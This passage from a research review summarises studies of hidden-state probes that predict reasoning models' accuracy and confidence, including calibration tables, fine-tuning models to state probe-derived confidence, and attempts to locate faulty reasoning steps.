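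The signal may partly reflect how soon an attempt reaches its final answer. In most pairs, the wrong attempt got there before the right one. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe picked the right attempt 76% of the time when the wrong one finished first, and 52% of the time otherwise. The same-question result also hasn't been clearly replicated. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another version of Ouro, and neither figure is distinguishable from guessing.

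Sarfati and colleagues found some evidence that hidden states can contain information missing from the written reasoning. They removed single news articles from prompts and found 107 cases in which the forecast moved by more than 0.05 but the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 78.5% of these cases, a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. But they measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, and a model fine-tuned to read the reasoning might have found differences that this method missed.

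### Between the reasoning and the answer

A probe can read a model as late as the end of its reasoning, just before it answers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe to read the last token before the answer, using sampled attempts at 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then tested the probe without changes on TriviaQA and three other factual datasets, with 1,000 questions from each and ten attempts per question.

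The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score for always predicting the model's average accuracy on each dataset. The stated-confidence AUROC for SimpleQA is calculated from a published average.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Brier, stated | Brier, probe | Brier, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
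| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.184 | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.455 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.416 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.628 | 0.704 | 0.532 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

The probe did unusually well on EntityQuestions, where it stayed calibrated with no correction even though the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 27%. On SimpleQA, the probe was far better than stated confidence but slightly worse than the constant prediction, which has the advantage of using the model's accuracy on the test questions. The pattern was similar for Ministral, whose probe had ECEs of 0.023 on TriviaQA and 0.106 on NQ-open, compared with 0.247 and 0.513 for stated confidence.

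The TriviaQA probe ranked answers well on maths but was poorly calibrated. On MATH-500, where Qwen was right 94% of the time, the probe had an AUROC of 0.864 and an ECE of 0.398. If its predictions were too low throughout, they averaged about 0.55. By contrast, question-only directions trained on trivia were close to chance on GSM8K. The hidden state after reasoning may show whether the model has settled on an answer, which could help predict success on both trivia and maths.

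Probes trained on maths problems also ranked correct answers above wrong ones well when they read the token just before the final answer. Sarfati and colleagues trained such probes on about 4,000 MATH problems and tested them on harder competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. For a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for stated confidence. However, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 compared with 0.143.

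Xi and colleagues found that a probe that had seen the reasoning was only a little better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones on the same question. On questions with both right and wrong attempts, the probe's within-question AUROC averaged 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Counting how often each answer appeared did about as well, at 0.637 and 0.669. When Qwen answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy and majority voting gave 77.1%, although at least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions.

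Even after the reasoning, the probe mainly predicts which questions the model can answer, much as P(IK) does. A head given only the question might have done nearly as well on these datasets. Xi and colleagues compared seven reading positions, but all came after the reasoning, so their results can't show how much it helped to read there rather than before it.

The probe also missed confident misconceptions. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers shuffled the options and looked at questions where Qwen's usual answer was the same wrong one in every order. Qwen was right about 4% of the time on these questions. The probe's average prediction was 0.67, and Qwen's stated confidence was 0.89.

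### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

A probe needs access to hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the model to write the probe's estimate as its stated confidence. This returns to an idea that Kadavath and colleagues had set aside in 2022. The new method has four steps:

1. The reasoning model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times, giving its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
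2. The probe scores each attempt, and software replaces the stated confidence with that score. In one attempt, the model names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and states a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The software changes 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and beside the answer, and leaves everything else alone, including the mistake.
3. Another language model checks that the wording still fits the new number. It would reject "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
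4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of these edited attempts.

A variant gives every attempt at a question the average probe score for that question. This suits a probe that can't reliably tell the attempts apart.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The last three columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA. ConfTuner is an existing method that trains the final confidence number directly with a Brier loss.

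| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets | Brier, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model, isotonic regression on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Trained on each attempt's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
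| Trained on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Training on probe scores removed most of the model's overconfidence, on the new datasets as well as on TriviaQA. Editing the confidence numbers was essential, since the same kind of training with unedited numbers still gave an ECE of 0.522 on the new datasets. The trained model was somewhat less well calibrated than the probe itself, which had an average ECE of 0.056 on the new datasets. The trained model's Brier score of 0.141 is a modest improvement on the score of about 0.175 it would get by always stating its average accuracy on each dataset.

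ConfTuner was better at ranking than probe-based training and had a slightly lower Brier score, but its confidence numbers were less consistent. When its responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for probe-based training.

Training on measured accuracy did worse, even though measured accuracy is the better label. With ten attempts per question, it was typically within 0.08 of Qwen's true accuracy, while the average probe score was off by about 0.19. To find out why, the researchers mixed the two kinds of label. Keeping the order of the measured accuracies but using the spread of the probe scores left the ECE on new datasets at 0.233. Keeping the probe's order but using the spread of the measured accuracies lowered it to 0.145. The probe's ranking of the training examples therefore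 helped most.

Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's ranking is easier to learn because it depends only on information in the hidden state. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't capture, and the model can only memorize that variation question by question. In support of this, the trained models reproduced labels ordered by the probe more closely than labels ordered by measured accuracy. But the experiment covered one model, and the explanation assumes that the base version represents questions in much the same way as the reasoning model whose hidden state the probe used.

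### Predicting failure without finding the faulty step

A head that predicts failure could be more useful if it also showed where the reasoning went wrong, because the model could then restart from that point. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests both abilities on hard maths problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The probes predicted final success fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. They were also well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024. But wrong answers are the minority, so a probe can be calibrated overall and still miss most of them. For the 8B model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the failures that remained recoverable to the end, 81% of those ruined by a particular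 step, and 80% of those that looked hopeless from the start.

To define the ruinous step, the researchers restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and measured how often it reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is the success rate from step $t$, the best chance still to come is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The faulty step is the first at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates after each of six steps are 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The faulty step is the fifth, not the third, because the success rate rises back to 0.25 after the fourth.

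The baseline for the probes was a rule that uses only length and always picks a step about the same fraction of the way through. This rule does well because the faulty step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the faulty one.

| Model | Probe | Probe correct | Length rule correct |
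|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Trained to point to the faulty step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on success rates from each step | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The 4B probe did worse than the length rule in all ten training runs, even though it took the whole attempt as input and was trained on this exact task. Averaging several of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one setting of the training loss but gave no clear gain with the other.

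The two tasks need different information. A head can predict final success partly by recognising hard problems, but this doesn't help it choose between steps of the same attempt. The change it has to detect may also be small, because in most of these attempts the best remaining chance of success was already low just before the faulty step.

Hidden states may still contain the information despite this result. The labels came from only 4 to 16 restarts at each tested step, so a large share of the labels may be a few steps off. The stored hidden states were also misaligned, and in about half of the attempts the one meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. Restarting the model is a more direct way to find the faulty step. A search using the stored restart results came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases, but the same results had been used to label the faulty steps, so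 a search with fresh restarts would probably do worse.
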